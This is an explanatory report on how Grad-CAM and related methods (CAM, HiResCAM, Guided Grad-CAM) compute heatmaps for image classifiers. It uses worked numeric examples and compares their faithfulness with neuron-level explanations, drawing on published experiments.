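# Grad-CAM heatmaps and neuron-level analysis: what explaining a single image can and cannot show about a network

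## Background: image classifiers, their neurons and two kinds of explanation

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining a single decision of an image-recognition network. For one image and one possible output, such as the class "dog", it produces a heatmap laid over the image, marking the regions that counted towards that output. Neuron-level analysis describes what one neuron, a component inside the network, responds to across many images.

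Researchers apply both methods to trained networks that were not designed to be interpretable. According to *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), such networks are hard to understand because their computation runs through many layers and their inputs are pixels, which mean almost nothing individually. Heatmaps address the first problem by linking the output directly to places in the image. Neuron descriptions address the second by searching inside the network for components that a person could name.

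### How a convolutional network computes a class score

Researchers developed Grad-CAM and neuron-level analysis around convolutional neural networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, which transformers have since replaced in some uses. The basic component of these networks is a filter, a small grid of numbers (weights) learned during training. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products, usually adding a constant to the sum.

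A 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Its weighted sum is 3 on a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, 0 on an evenly grey patch, and −3 on a patch that runs from bright to dark. Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The filter and ReLU together therefore detect vertical edges that go from dark to bright, from left to right.

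The network slides the same filter over the whole image, producing a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Reusing the same weights keeps the network small. A 5 × 5 filter on a greyscale image has 25 weights, while a component with its own connection to every pixel of a 100 × 100 image would need 10,000. Each layer has many filters and produces many feature maps, and each filter in the next layer takes a small window of all these maps as its input. Between layers, pooling steps shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Values in later feature maps depend on larger areas of the original photograph.

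Depth also changes what the filters respond to. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) summarises earlier findings that filters in early layers detect colours, as well as stripes and edges at particular angles, while some filters in later layers respond to specific parts and kinds of object. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) uses the last convolutional layer for its heatmaps because the filters there respond to class-specific content such as object parts, and the feature maps still preserve the layout of the image, though coarsely. The paper gives the size of these maps as 14 × 14 in VGG, a widely used network of the period.

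In the literature on describing neurons, "neuron" usually means a whole channel, which is one filter together with the feature map it produces. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) explicitly adopt this usage in *CLIP-Dissect* and attribute it to previous work. Other writers count every position in the feature map as a separate neuron, with all of them sharing one filter. A layer with 512 filters and 14 × 14 feature maps has 512 neurons under the first definition and 100,352 under the second. In this report, "neuron" means a channel. To get a single activation for a neuron on a given image, researchers have to summarise its feature map, and Oikarinen and Weng do this by averaging over all positions.

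After the last convolutional layer, the network turns its feature maps into one number per class, called the class score. Some designs, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, average each map to a single value and then compute a weighted sum of those values for each class. Others feed the maps into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position of every map, and some stack several such layers. The softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM and related methods use the score before that conversion. Unlike the raw score, the probability for "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell.

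The gradient is the change in the class score divided by the very small change in an activation that causes it. If raising an activation from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the score from 7.20 to 7.23, the gradient is 0.03 divided by 0.01, or 3. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the activations in a layer. In a deep network, these gradients depend on the image. For example, if an image makes the input to a later ReLU negative, the ReLU outputs zero, and a very small change in an earlier activation doesn't change that output. The gradient along that path is therefore zero, even if a large change in the activation would change the score.

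### Two questions about one model

An explanation of a classifier can explain why it gave a particular output for one image, or what some part of it does in general. The two can differ even in a model as simple as the regression y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which Draelos and Carin (2020) use as an example in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They explain the model by looking at the weights w₁ and w₂, and a single prediction by looking at the products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂.

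Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same idea with numbers in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Their model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, with weights of 1.05 and 10. Their investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The table adds an invented second investor who favors the second investment instead.

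| | Investment 1 | Investment 2 | Predicted capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.05 | 10 | |
| Investor A puts in | $100,000 | $1,000 | |
| Product for investor A | $105,000 | $10,000 | $115,000 |
| Investor B puts in | $1,000 | $20,000 | |
| Product for investor B | $1,050 | $200,000 | $201,050 |

(Ancona and colleagues print $1,000 for investor A's second product, but their own total of $115,000 requires $10,000.)

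The weights are the same for everybody and favour investment 2 by almost ten to one, so they are the right guide to where to put the next dollar. But most of investor A's capital came from investment 1, so it would be wrong to explain A's result by the larger weight. Somebody who saw only A's products might just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that investment 1 is the better one.

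The products also implicitly assume a comparison with investing nothing. If we instead ask why A ends up with more than a neighbour who put $99,500 into investment 1 and nothing into investment 2, the first investment explains $525 of the gap and the second explains $10,000. The ranking flips, although neither the model nor A's choices have changed. An explanation of one output always depends on a baseline like this, even when it is unstated.

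In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider methods that score each input feature for one prediction. They impose three common requirements: the scores must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a feature that never affects the output must score zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of models must equal the weighted sum of those models' scores. For a linear model, every method that meets all three gives each feature the same score, its weight times its difference from the baseline. For a smooth but curved model, the score includes an extra term, and under a further continuity condition, the maximum size of that term grows with the curvature. Deep networks are far from linear, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that existing methods give inconsistent scores for the same network and input.

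The two kinds of explanation are usually called "global" and "local", but papers use these words in opposite ways. Draelos and Carin call the weights global and the products local. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) likewise treats the coefficients of a linear model as a global attribution, and *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, uses "local" only for explanations of specific decisions. Ancona and colleagues instead call the gradient local, because it describes tiny changes around one point, and the product global, because it describes the full effect of a feature relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) follows their usage and notes that other work differs. The terms "input-specific explanation" and "neuron-level explanation" avoid this confusion. The first accounts for one output on one input, and the second accounts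 for what a neuron responds to, or does, across many inputs.

### From the regression to the network

Draelos and Carin point out that a convolutional network with one fully connected layer at the end is a feature extractor followed by a regression. If the network averages each feature map before that layer, the regression has exactly one input per neuron.

In a last layer with only three neurons, the weights for the class "dog" might be 4 for neuron A, 1 for neuron B and −2 for neuron C. For one photograph, A's feature map is a 2 × 2 grid with a 2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so its average is 0.5. B averages 3 and C averages 0. Multiplying each average by its weight gives 2, 3 and 0, which add up to a "dog" score of 5. Neuron A has four times B's weight, but B contributed more to this score. The average doesn't show that A was active in only one corner, so heatmap methods go back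 to the feature map for that information.

In the investment model, x₁ stands for the dollars in a certain investment, but neuron A comes without a label. Its weight of 4 means that activity in A raises the score for "dog", and the product of 2 is how much it raises the score on this photograph. You can't tell from either number whether A responds to snouts, fur or dog leads. To find out, someone has to run other images through the network and compare those that activate A with those that don't.

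In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define the goal of a neuron explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. The explanation should therefore distinguish inputs that produce a high activation from those that do not. In their example, a neuron is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" is the right description, but "dog", "pet" and "animal" would fit equally well if we saw only one of the dog pictures. Their definition covers only what activates a neuron, as do most published neuron explanations by their account. Such a description does not establish how the neuron affects the network's output.

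Researchers who work on heatmaps and those who work on neurons both distinguish explaining a decision about one image from describing the network itself. Selvaraju and colleagues discuss an older technique that synthesises an image, without using a photograph, to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. In the later text of *Grad-CAM*, they distinguish this technique from their own method because such images are "not specific to a single input image and visualize a model overall". Hernandez and colleagues present MILAN, their procedure for describing neurons in ordinary language, as working on "individual features rather than input-conditional decisions". One of their examples is a neuron in a scene classifier that is active for patches of grass near animals but not for grass without animals. This is a fairly detailed fact about the network, but it does not show whether the neuron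 made any difference to the label of a given farm photograph. Hernandez and colleagues also concede that the image regions that activate a neuron do not completely characterise its function in the wider network.

The two lines of work are about the same age. Erhan and colleagues were visualising individual neurons in 2009. Work on heatmaps grew quickly after 2012, when the network AlexNet won the ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin and made the need for explanations pressing. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus contributed to both lines. They slid a grey square across a photograph and mapped how far the class score fell at each position, and also showed how single neurons responded to the same photographs. Bau remarks that the neurons' responses in that figure seem unrelated to the places where covering the image changed the output. He is judging a few pictures by eye, but his observation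 fits the regression, where a component can be highly active and still contribute little to the output. Bau also criticises the covering method for handling one image at a time and producing no findings that generalise beyond that image.

Grad-CAM followed in October 2016. Network Dissection, which Oikarinen and Weng credit as the first automatic method for labelling individual neurons, came out in 2017. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect came out in 2022. Grad-CAM is a heatmap method, but it uses neurons to calculate the heatmap. For the chosen image and class, it gives each neuron in a layer one importance value, then merges the neurons' feature maps into a single picture.

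## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for one image

Grad-CAM works on a trained convolutional network without retraining or added layers. Each heatmap takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate that this is roughly a tenth of the computation needed by methods that run the network again on each altered version of the image.

### From the image to the neuron weights

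Grad-CAM starts with an ordinary forward pass of the image through the network. It keeps the class scores and the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It takes the maps after the ReLU, so every activation in them is zero or positive. In VGG-16, this layer has 512 neurons, each with a 14 × 14 map.

The user then picks the target score. This is usually the score of the top-ranked class, but Grad-CAM works for any class the network scores. The main illustration in Selvaraju and colleagues is a photograph of a dog and a cat, with one heatmap for "boxer" (the dog's breed) and another for "tiger cat". Both heatmaps use the same feature maps and differ only because the two scores have different gradients.

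The backward pass starts at the class scores, with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class, so that only the chosen score affects the gradients. It runs back to the last convolutional layer and produces one gradient for each position in each of that layer's feature maps, or 100,352 gradients in VGG-16.

Grad-CAM averages these gradients over each map to get one number per neuron, the neuron weight:

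$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here yᶜ is the score for class c, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions in the map. The sum runs over all positions, and the fraction after it is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation at one position.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.02. If every activation in its 14 × 14 map rose by the same tiny amount, the score would rise by 3.92 times that amount (0.02 × 196 positions). Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. Those layers may compute a complicated curved function, which Grad-CAM replaces with a straight-line approximation that has one slope per neuron. The approximation is meant for activations close to the ones this image produced, and it can be badly wrong about a large change, such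 as switching the neuron off.

### From the weights to the heatmap

Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its neuron's weight, adds up the results position by position and applies a ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The ReLU comes after the addition, so a neuron with a negative weight can cancel some of the evidence from other neurons at the same position. Only positions where the total is positive stay in the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the rest because they want to show what supports the chosen class, and because they expect negative positions to belong to other classes in the image.

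The result is a grid the same size as the feature maps. To lay a 14 × 14 grid over a 224 × 224 photograph, the software enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels by blending the nearest values. Each grid value covers a square about 16 pixels wide. The heatmap's smooth outlines come from this blending, not from anything the network computed at that level of detail.

The last step rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into colours, which removes any information about how strong the evidence was. In one experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the correct animals. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness to adversarial changes, which is fair with respect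 to locating the animals. But it also means that a heatmap for a class the network gives almost no probability can look just as definite as one for its top choice.

### An example with two neurons

The whole calculation fits in a small table if the last convolutional layer has only two neurons, each with a 2 × 2 feature map. In the table, a slash separates the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

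| | Feature map | Gradients | Neuron weight | Weight × feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4, 2 / 0, 0 | 0, 2 / 1, 1 | 1 | 4, 2 / 0, 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0, 0 / 1, 0 | 1, −1 / −2, −2 | −1 | 0, 0 / −1, 0 |
| Sum | | | | 4, 2 / −1, 0 |
| Heatmap after the ReLU | | | | 4, 2 / 0, 0 |

Neuron 1's gradients add up to 4, and dividing by the four positions gives a weight of 1. Neuron 2's gradients add up to −4, which gives a weight of −1. Neuron 2 is active only in the bottom left corner, where it makes the weighted sum negative, and the ReLU replaces that value with zero. After rescaling, the top left corner has a value of 1 and the top right corner 0.5. The enlarged heatmap is brightest at the top left, fades towards the right and is dark along the bottom.

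The top left corner is the brightest even though neuron 1's gradient there is 0. The weight of 1 comes entirely from the other three positions, and averaging can cause serious errors this way.

### Tests of the design

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their choices by measuring how well the heatmaps locate objects in ImageNet photographs. For the network's top-ranked class, they kept every pixel whose value was at least 15% of the heatmap's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They then compared this box with the annotated one. The top-1 localization error is the percentage of images where this procedure fails.

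Standard Grad-CAM had an error of 59.65%, which rose to 74.98% without the ReLU. The paper's explanation is that negative values reflect confusion between several classes in the image. The way the heatmap is rescaled may also contribute. A cut-off at 15% of a positive maximum already excludes negative values, so if it applied to the raw sums, removing the ReLU should hardly change the box. But if the software first shifts the map so that its lowest value becomes zero, the box can change. In the two-neuron example, this shift turns the sum into 5, 3 / 0, 1, and the bottom right corner, which had no evidence either way, passes the cut-off of 0.75.

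The same test gives much weaker support for the other choices. Taking the largest gradient in each map instead of the average gave an error of 59.96%, only 0.31 points above the standard method. Using absolute gradients, which ignores whether an activation raises or lowers the score, did better than the standard method, with an error of 58.19%.

Selvaraju and colleagues caution that the test doesn't fully measure whether a heatmap separates one class from another, because most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. In the two-neuron example, using absolute gradients makes neuron 2's weight 1.5 instead of −1, and the heatmap becomes 4, 2 / 1.5, 0. The heatmap now marks the bottom left corner as evidence for the class, although neuron 2's activity there lowers the score. This mistake may do no harm in a photograph with a single object, since the extra region could well be part of that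 object.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried two altered rules, taken from other methods, for passing gradients back through the ReLUs. The Guided Backpropagation rule reduced the error slightly, to 59.14%, but made the heatmaps less specific to the chosen class. The Deconvolution rule, which discards negative gradients, raised the error to 83.95%. They conclude that negative gradients carry information that distinguishes the classes.

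(The paper's main results give a lower error, 56.51%, for standard Grad-CAM on VGG-16. The two tests differ in how many crops of each photograph they use, but the 2016 and 2019 versions of the paper disagree about which of them used ten.)

The evidence for which layer to use comes from example images. In AlexNet and VGG-16, heatmaps for "tiger cat" get steadily worse at earlier convolutional layers. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to earlier activations depending on a smaller area of the image and earlier filters responding only to local features. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmaps locate both the cat and the dog throughout the last group of layers, where the feature maps are all the same size. They fail in earlier groups, before the network shrinks the maps to that size. The equations work at any convolutional layer, but most of the evidence that the heatmaps are useful comes from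 the last one.

### Class activation mapping as a special case

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM). Zhou, Khosla and colleagues developed CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) for networks that average each feature map before a single linear layer. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this averaging, called global average pooling, as a replacement for fully connected layers. Averaging has no parameters to learn, so it can't overfit, and it makes the network less sensitive to where an object appears in the image.

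In such a network, the score for class c is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\right)$$

where w is the learned weight that connects neuron k to class c. The second form only changes the order of the sums. The expression in its brackets has one value for each position, and this grid of values is the CAM heatmap. The average of the grid is exactly the class score, apart from a constant term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it made almost no difference to accuracy. Each position's share of the score is therefore a matter of arithmetic, with no approximation involved.

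The three-neuron "dog" example from the background section illustrates this. The weights for neurons A, B and C were 4, 1 and −2. Neuron A had a 2 in one corner of its map, neuron B averaged 3 and neuron C averaged 0. If A's 2 is in the top left corner and B is 3 everywhere, the CAM heatmap is 11 in the top left corner and 3 in the other three. These four values average 5, which was the "dog" score.

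To see what Grad-CAM does with the same network, consider a very small increase in one activation of neuron k. It raises the average of that map by 1/Z of the increase, and the score by w/Z of the increase. The gradient is therefore w/Z at every position, and so is the average of the gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{w_k^c}{Z} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

Grad-CAM's weighted sum is thus the CAM heatmap divided by Z. In the example, the neuron weights are 1, 0.25 and −0.5, and the weighted sum is 2.75, 0.75 / 0.75, 0.75. Rescaling removes the constant factor, so the two heatmaps look identical, except that Grad-CAM sets any negative values to zero. The workshop version by Selvaraju and colleagues describes the two methods' weights as equal, but the derivation in the full paper includes the factor of Z. In their ImageNet test on GoogLeNet, which uses average pooling, CAM and Grad-CAM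 had the same error rates, 60.09% for the top-ranked class and 49.34% for the top five.

In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, the neuron weight w/Z does not depend on the image. Each neuron's weight for "dog" is the same on every photograph, and only the feature maps change. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all have this design, and *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) describes average pooling before the final linear layer as the more common design by then. For these networks, the neuron weights can be read off the last layer without running a backward pass.

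VGG-16, by contrast, has several layers after its last convolutional layer: a pooling step that keeps only the largest values, then fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. These make the gradients, and therefore the neuron weights, vary from image to image.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the neuron weight as the importance of a neuron for a particular decision. In a ResNet, this description is misleading at the layer where people normally use Grad-CAM. The weight there corresponds to a coefficient in the regression from the background section, and it has to be multiplied by the neuron's activation to describe one prediction. A neuron can have the largest weight for "dog" and be inactive on a particular dog photograph. A text explanation that names the ten neurons with the highest weights for "dog" would name the same ten for every image.

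The gradients are the same for every image only when the feature maps go directly into the pooling step and the target is a raw class score. They depend on the image at earlier layers of the same ResNet, where they pass through further ReLUs, and also when the target is the probability after the softmax.

### The original localization results

CAM requires a particular design, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild networks that lacked it. For VGG, they replaced the layers after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 neurons, average pooling and a linear layer. They then trained the modified network further on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Its classification error was 33.4%, compared with 31.2% for the original. Grad-CAM works on the original network, so it avoids both the retraining and the increase in error.

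The table gives Selvaraju and colleagues' results for VGG-16 on ImageNet, as percentages of images. The top-5 test allows five guesses at the class, each with its own box. Zhang and colleagues' c-MWP method uses a probabilistic rule to trace a class score back through the network. The pixel gradient method uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel.

| Method | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localization error | Top-5 localization error |
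|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 30.38 | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| c-MWP | 30.38 | 70.92 | 63.04 |
| CAM (rebuilt network) | 33.40 | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.38 | 56.51 | 46.41 |

Grad-CAM clearly did better than the two methods that use the same unaltered network. It led CAM by only 0.69 points on the top-1 test and trailed it on the top-5 test. The top-1 lead may not reflect better heatmaps, because success on this test requires both the right class and an accurate box, according to Zhou and colleagues. Grad-CAM's network named the right class for 69.62% of images. By that definition of success, 43.49% of images had both the right class and an accurate box, so about 62% of the correct classifications came with an accurate box. The same calculation for CAM gives about 64%. Grad-CAM's advantage here is that it produces boxes of about the same quality without making the classifier worse.

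The second test was the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its heatmap falls on an object of the named class. The original version, also from Zhang and colleagues, uses only classes present in the image, so it can't penalise a method that produces a confident heatmap for an absent object. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore made heatmaps for the network's five top-ranked classes and let the method reject a class if the maximum of its heatmap was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP scored 60.30%, but these scores don't show how much of the gap comes from pointing at objects that are present and how much comes from rejecting classes that are absent. The paper identifies the network as GoogLeNet in a footnote but as VGG-16 in the appendix.

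The third test used heatmaps to train a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. *Seed, Expand and Constrain* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) had shown how to do this without pixel-level annotations. The method takes the brightest parts of CAM heatmaps as seeds, expands them to a plausible object size and pushes their edges towards visible boundaries in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced the CAM seeds with Grad-CAM seeds and reported that intersection over union on the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset rose from 44.6% to 49.6%. Intersection over union is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover.

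However, Kolesnikov and Lampert report 50.7 on the dataset's validation images and 51.7 on its test images, using CAM seeds. Both figures are higher than the Grad-CAM result, and the CAM baseline of 44.6 is about six points below the lower one, so the comparison is poor evidence that Grad-CAM provides better seeds. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture of two people in which the segmentation covers only their faces. Kolesnikov and Lampert likewise find that seeds tend to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a person's face. In another Grad-CAM failure, the segmentation misses some bicycles, probably because their frames are too thin for a 14 × 14 grid.

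A heatmap scores well on all three tests if it covers the object. Draelos and Carin argue against using such scores to measure explanation quality, since a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct explanation would then highlight the tracks and score badly. The results do show that Grad-CAM can find objects using a network that learned only from image-level labels. Researchers have used occlusion tests, among other methods, to study the separate question of whether the highlighted regions are the ones the network used.

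### Guided Grad-CAM

A heatmap for "tiger cat" can cover the cat without showing why the network chose that kind of cat. Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail by combining the heatmap with Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients back to the pixels. At each ReLU, Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero, which is meant to keep pixels that activate neurons and drop pixels that suppress them. Guided Backpropagation alone produces sharp pictures, but its pictures of the dog and cat photograph are nearly identical for the two classes.

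Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation picture. The product is zero wherever the heatmap is zero, so for "tiger cat" the dog disappears and the cat's stripes, ears and eyes remain.

Nearly all the information about the class in this picture comes from the coarse heatmap. All the detail within a highlighted region comes from Guided Backpropagation, which hardly distinguishes between classes, so the stripes are weak evidence that the network used stripes to decide on "tiger cat". Draelos and Carin also cite work by Nie and colleagues showing that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would produce visible stripes whether or not the network used them.

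### Reversing the gradients

Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that highlights evidence against a class. It reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. They call the result a counterfactual explanation because removing the highlighted content should make the network more confident in the class.

Reversing the gradients changes the weights in the two-neuron example from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1. The weighted sum becomes −4, −2 / 1, 0, and the ReLU keeps only the bottom left corner, which the ordinary heatmap set to zero. Reversing the gradients always reverses the sign of the whole sum, so the two heatmaps show its positive and negative parts, each rescaled separately.

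The counterfactual method uses the gradients at the original image to predict what removing part of the image would do. It never removes that part and checks the result, although the word "counterfactual" suggests it does. In a network with average pooling followed by one linear layer, the prediction is exact if removal means setting the last convolutional layer's activations at one position to zero. Covering the corresponding part of the photograph is a different change, because it also affects activations at neighbouring positions and adds something new to the image, such as a grey square.

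### Targets other than classes

The first equation works with any differentiable number that the network computes from the feature maps, including numbers other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to a captioning system called neuraltalk2, in which VGG-16 processes the photograph and a language network writes a sentence about it. In place of a class score, they use the logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the whole caption. For one photograph, the heatmap covers the pizza and the man mentioned in the caption, but not a nearby woman whom the caption doesn't mention.

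The Grad-CAM researchers tested whether heatmaps highlight the part of a photograph that a caption describes. They used DenseCap to write captions for boxes within a photograph, then computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for those captions in neuraltalk2, a captioning model that had never received any boxes. The average heatmap value was 3.27 times as high inside the box the caption described as outside it, compared with a ratio of 1 for an even heatmap. The ratio was 2.32 for Guided Backpropagation and 6.38 for Guided Grad-CAM.

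The target can also be a single word. A captioning network writes one word at a time and gives every word in its vocabulary a score at each step. To explain "bench", Grad-CAM starts the backward pass from that word's score at the step where it appears in the caption. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, using a captioning network called Show and Tell. The brightest point of the heatmap fell on an object of the right category 30.0% of the time. That is much less impressive than the paper's several convincing examples suggest, but it is hard to say how good it is because the paper gives no score for another method or for random points on this test.

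In visual question answering, the network receives a photograph and a question and typically chooses from about 1,000 possible answers. Each answer has a score, as a class does in classification, so Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any answer, including those the network doesn't choose. For example, one photograph shows a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, and the question asks for its colour. The heatmap for "red" covers the lower part of the hydrant, the heatmap for "yellow" covers the cap, and the heatmap for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant.

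## Why averaging the gradients can highlight places the model did not use

Grad-CAM gives each neuron a single weight for the whole image. As Draelos and Carin point out, a neuron's contribution to the heatmap therefore always has the same shape as its feature map. The weight can scale the map's values or reverse their sign, but it cannot change their relative sizes. The gradients, however, can differ from position to position. The same neuron may raise the class score in one corner of the image, have no effect in another and lower the score somewhere else, and averaging the gradients removes these differences.

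This error occurs in the two-neuron example from the previous section. Suppose the feature maps go directly into one fully connected layer with no constant term. The layer has a separate weight for each of the eight activations, equal to its gradient in the earlier table. Multiplying each activation by its own weight gives its exact contribution to the class score.

| | Feature map | Gradients (the layer's weights) | Activation × weight |
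|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4, 2 / 0, 0 | 0, 2 / 1, 1 | 0, 4 / 0, 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0, 0 / 1, 0 | 1, −1 / −2, −2 | 0, 0 / −2, 0 |
| Sum | | | 0, 4 / −2, 0 |

The class score is 4 − 2 = 2, and all the evidence for the class is in the top right corner. Grad-CAM's weighted sum was 4, 2 / −1, 0, which is highest in the top left. Neuron 1 has an activation of 4 there but a weight of 0, so changing that 4 to any other number would leave the score at 2.

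### HiResCAM and its proof

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping), skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the results over all neurons:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication. In the example, the sum has rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0), and the ReLU leaves only the 4 in the top right corner.

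The proof that HiResCAM is faithful applies to networks with exactly one fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer. In such a network, the class score is

$$y^c = b + \sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_{ij}^{k} A_{ij}^k\right)$$

where w is the layer's weight for neuron k at position (i, j) and b is a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is the weight w on that activation. The expression in brackets is therefore HiResCAM's value at that position before the ReLU. A value of 3 means that the position added exactly 3 to the score, and the values over the whole grid add up to the score minus the constant. Grad-CAM replaces all of a neuron's weights with their average, which breaks this equality.

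Draelos and Carin suggest that the averaging in Grad-CAM comes from CAM, where it does no harm. In the average-pooling networks that CAM requires, such as standard ResNets, each neuron's gradient is the same at every position, so HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) also found Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps almost indistinguishable on images made from malware files.

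### Experiments on photographs and CT scans

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to modify ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They replaced the average pooling with an extra convolutional layer of 512 neurons, followed by one fully connected layer, and trained the networks further on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. On the 1,449 validation images, they measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network used. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, and HiResCAM's was zero for every class.

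The zeros follow from the proof, not from experiment, because HiResCAM's own values define which locations count as used. The figures for Grad-CAM measure how much its heatmaps differ from HiResCAM's, but they have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell from them whether a person would notice the difference.

Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps, each pair containing one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM for the same photograph and class. Five of the 42 workers answered three questions about each pair, giving 3,750 ratings. Workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother or rounder for all 20, and as more focused on the named object for 18. The size ratings varied a lot by class. For dogs, 71% of ratings called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and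 68%.

In these networks, Grad-CAM's heatmaps explain the score less accurately than HiResCAM's, but someone choosing by eye would usually prefer them because they are tidier. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marks only the plant for "potted plant", while HiResCAM also marks other parts of the image. Someone using Grad-CAM to check whether the network relies on the background would miss that it does.

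The error can also make a good network look bad. Draelos and Carin applied both methods to AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In two examples of lung abnormalities, HiResCAM marks the lungs, while Grad-CAM marks the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might conclude that the network had used the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin chose these scans to illustrate the error, so we can't infer from them how often it happens.

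### A network with no access to part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the methods without using HiResCAM as the standard of correctness. They built a version of VGG-16 in which the fully connected layers receive nothing from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of each last-layer feature map. Activations in the upper rows still depend on pixels somewhat further down, so only the bottom 24% of the photograph has no influence on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

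The test used 200 images, half pasted together from photographs and half generated with DALL·E 3. Each contains two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the unused strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues squared the heatmap's values, added them up and took the square root, first for the strip and then for the whole image. They then divided the strip's result by the whole image's. This ratio should be zero, but for Grad-CAM it averaged 22.7% on the composites and 21.6% on the generated images. Those are substantial amounts, though lower than the roughly 49% that a perfectly even heatmap would give.

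HiResCAM's ratio was zero because HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, and the gradients in the blocked rows are exactly zero. This holds even though Draelos and Carin's proof doesn't cover this network, which has three fully connected layers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for a much simpler network with random weights, whose classifier ignores the lower half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive even in the ignored half, wherever the image isn't blank. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, which found the error in a trained network. With random weights, the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the expected value after the ReLU is positive because negative sums are set to zero.

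### Limits of the guarantee

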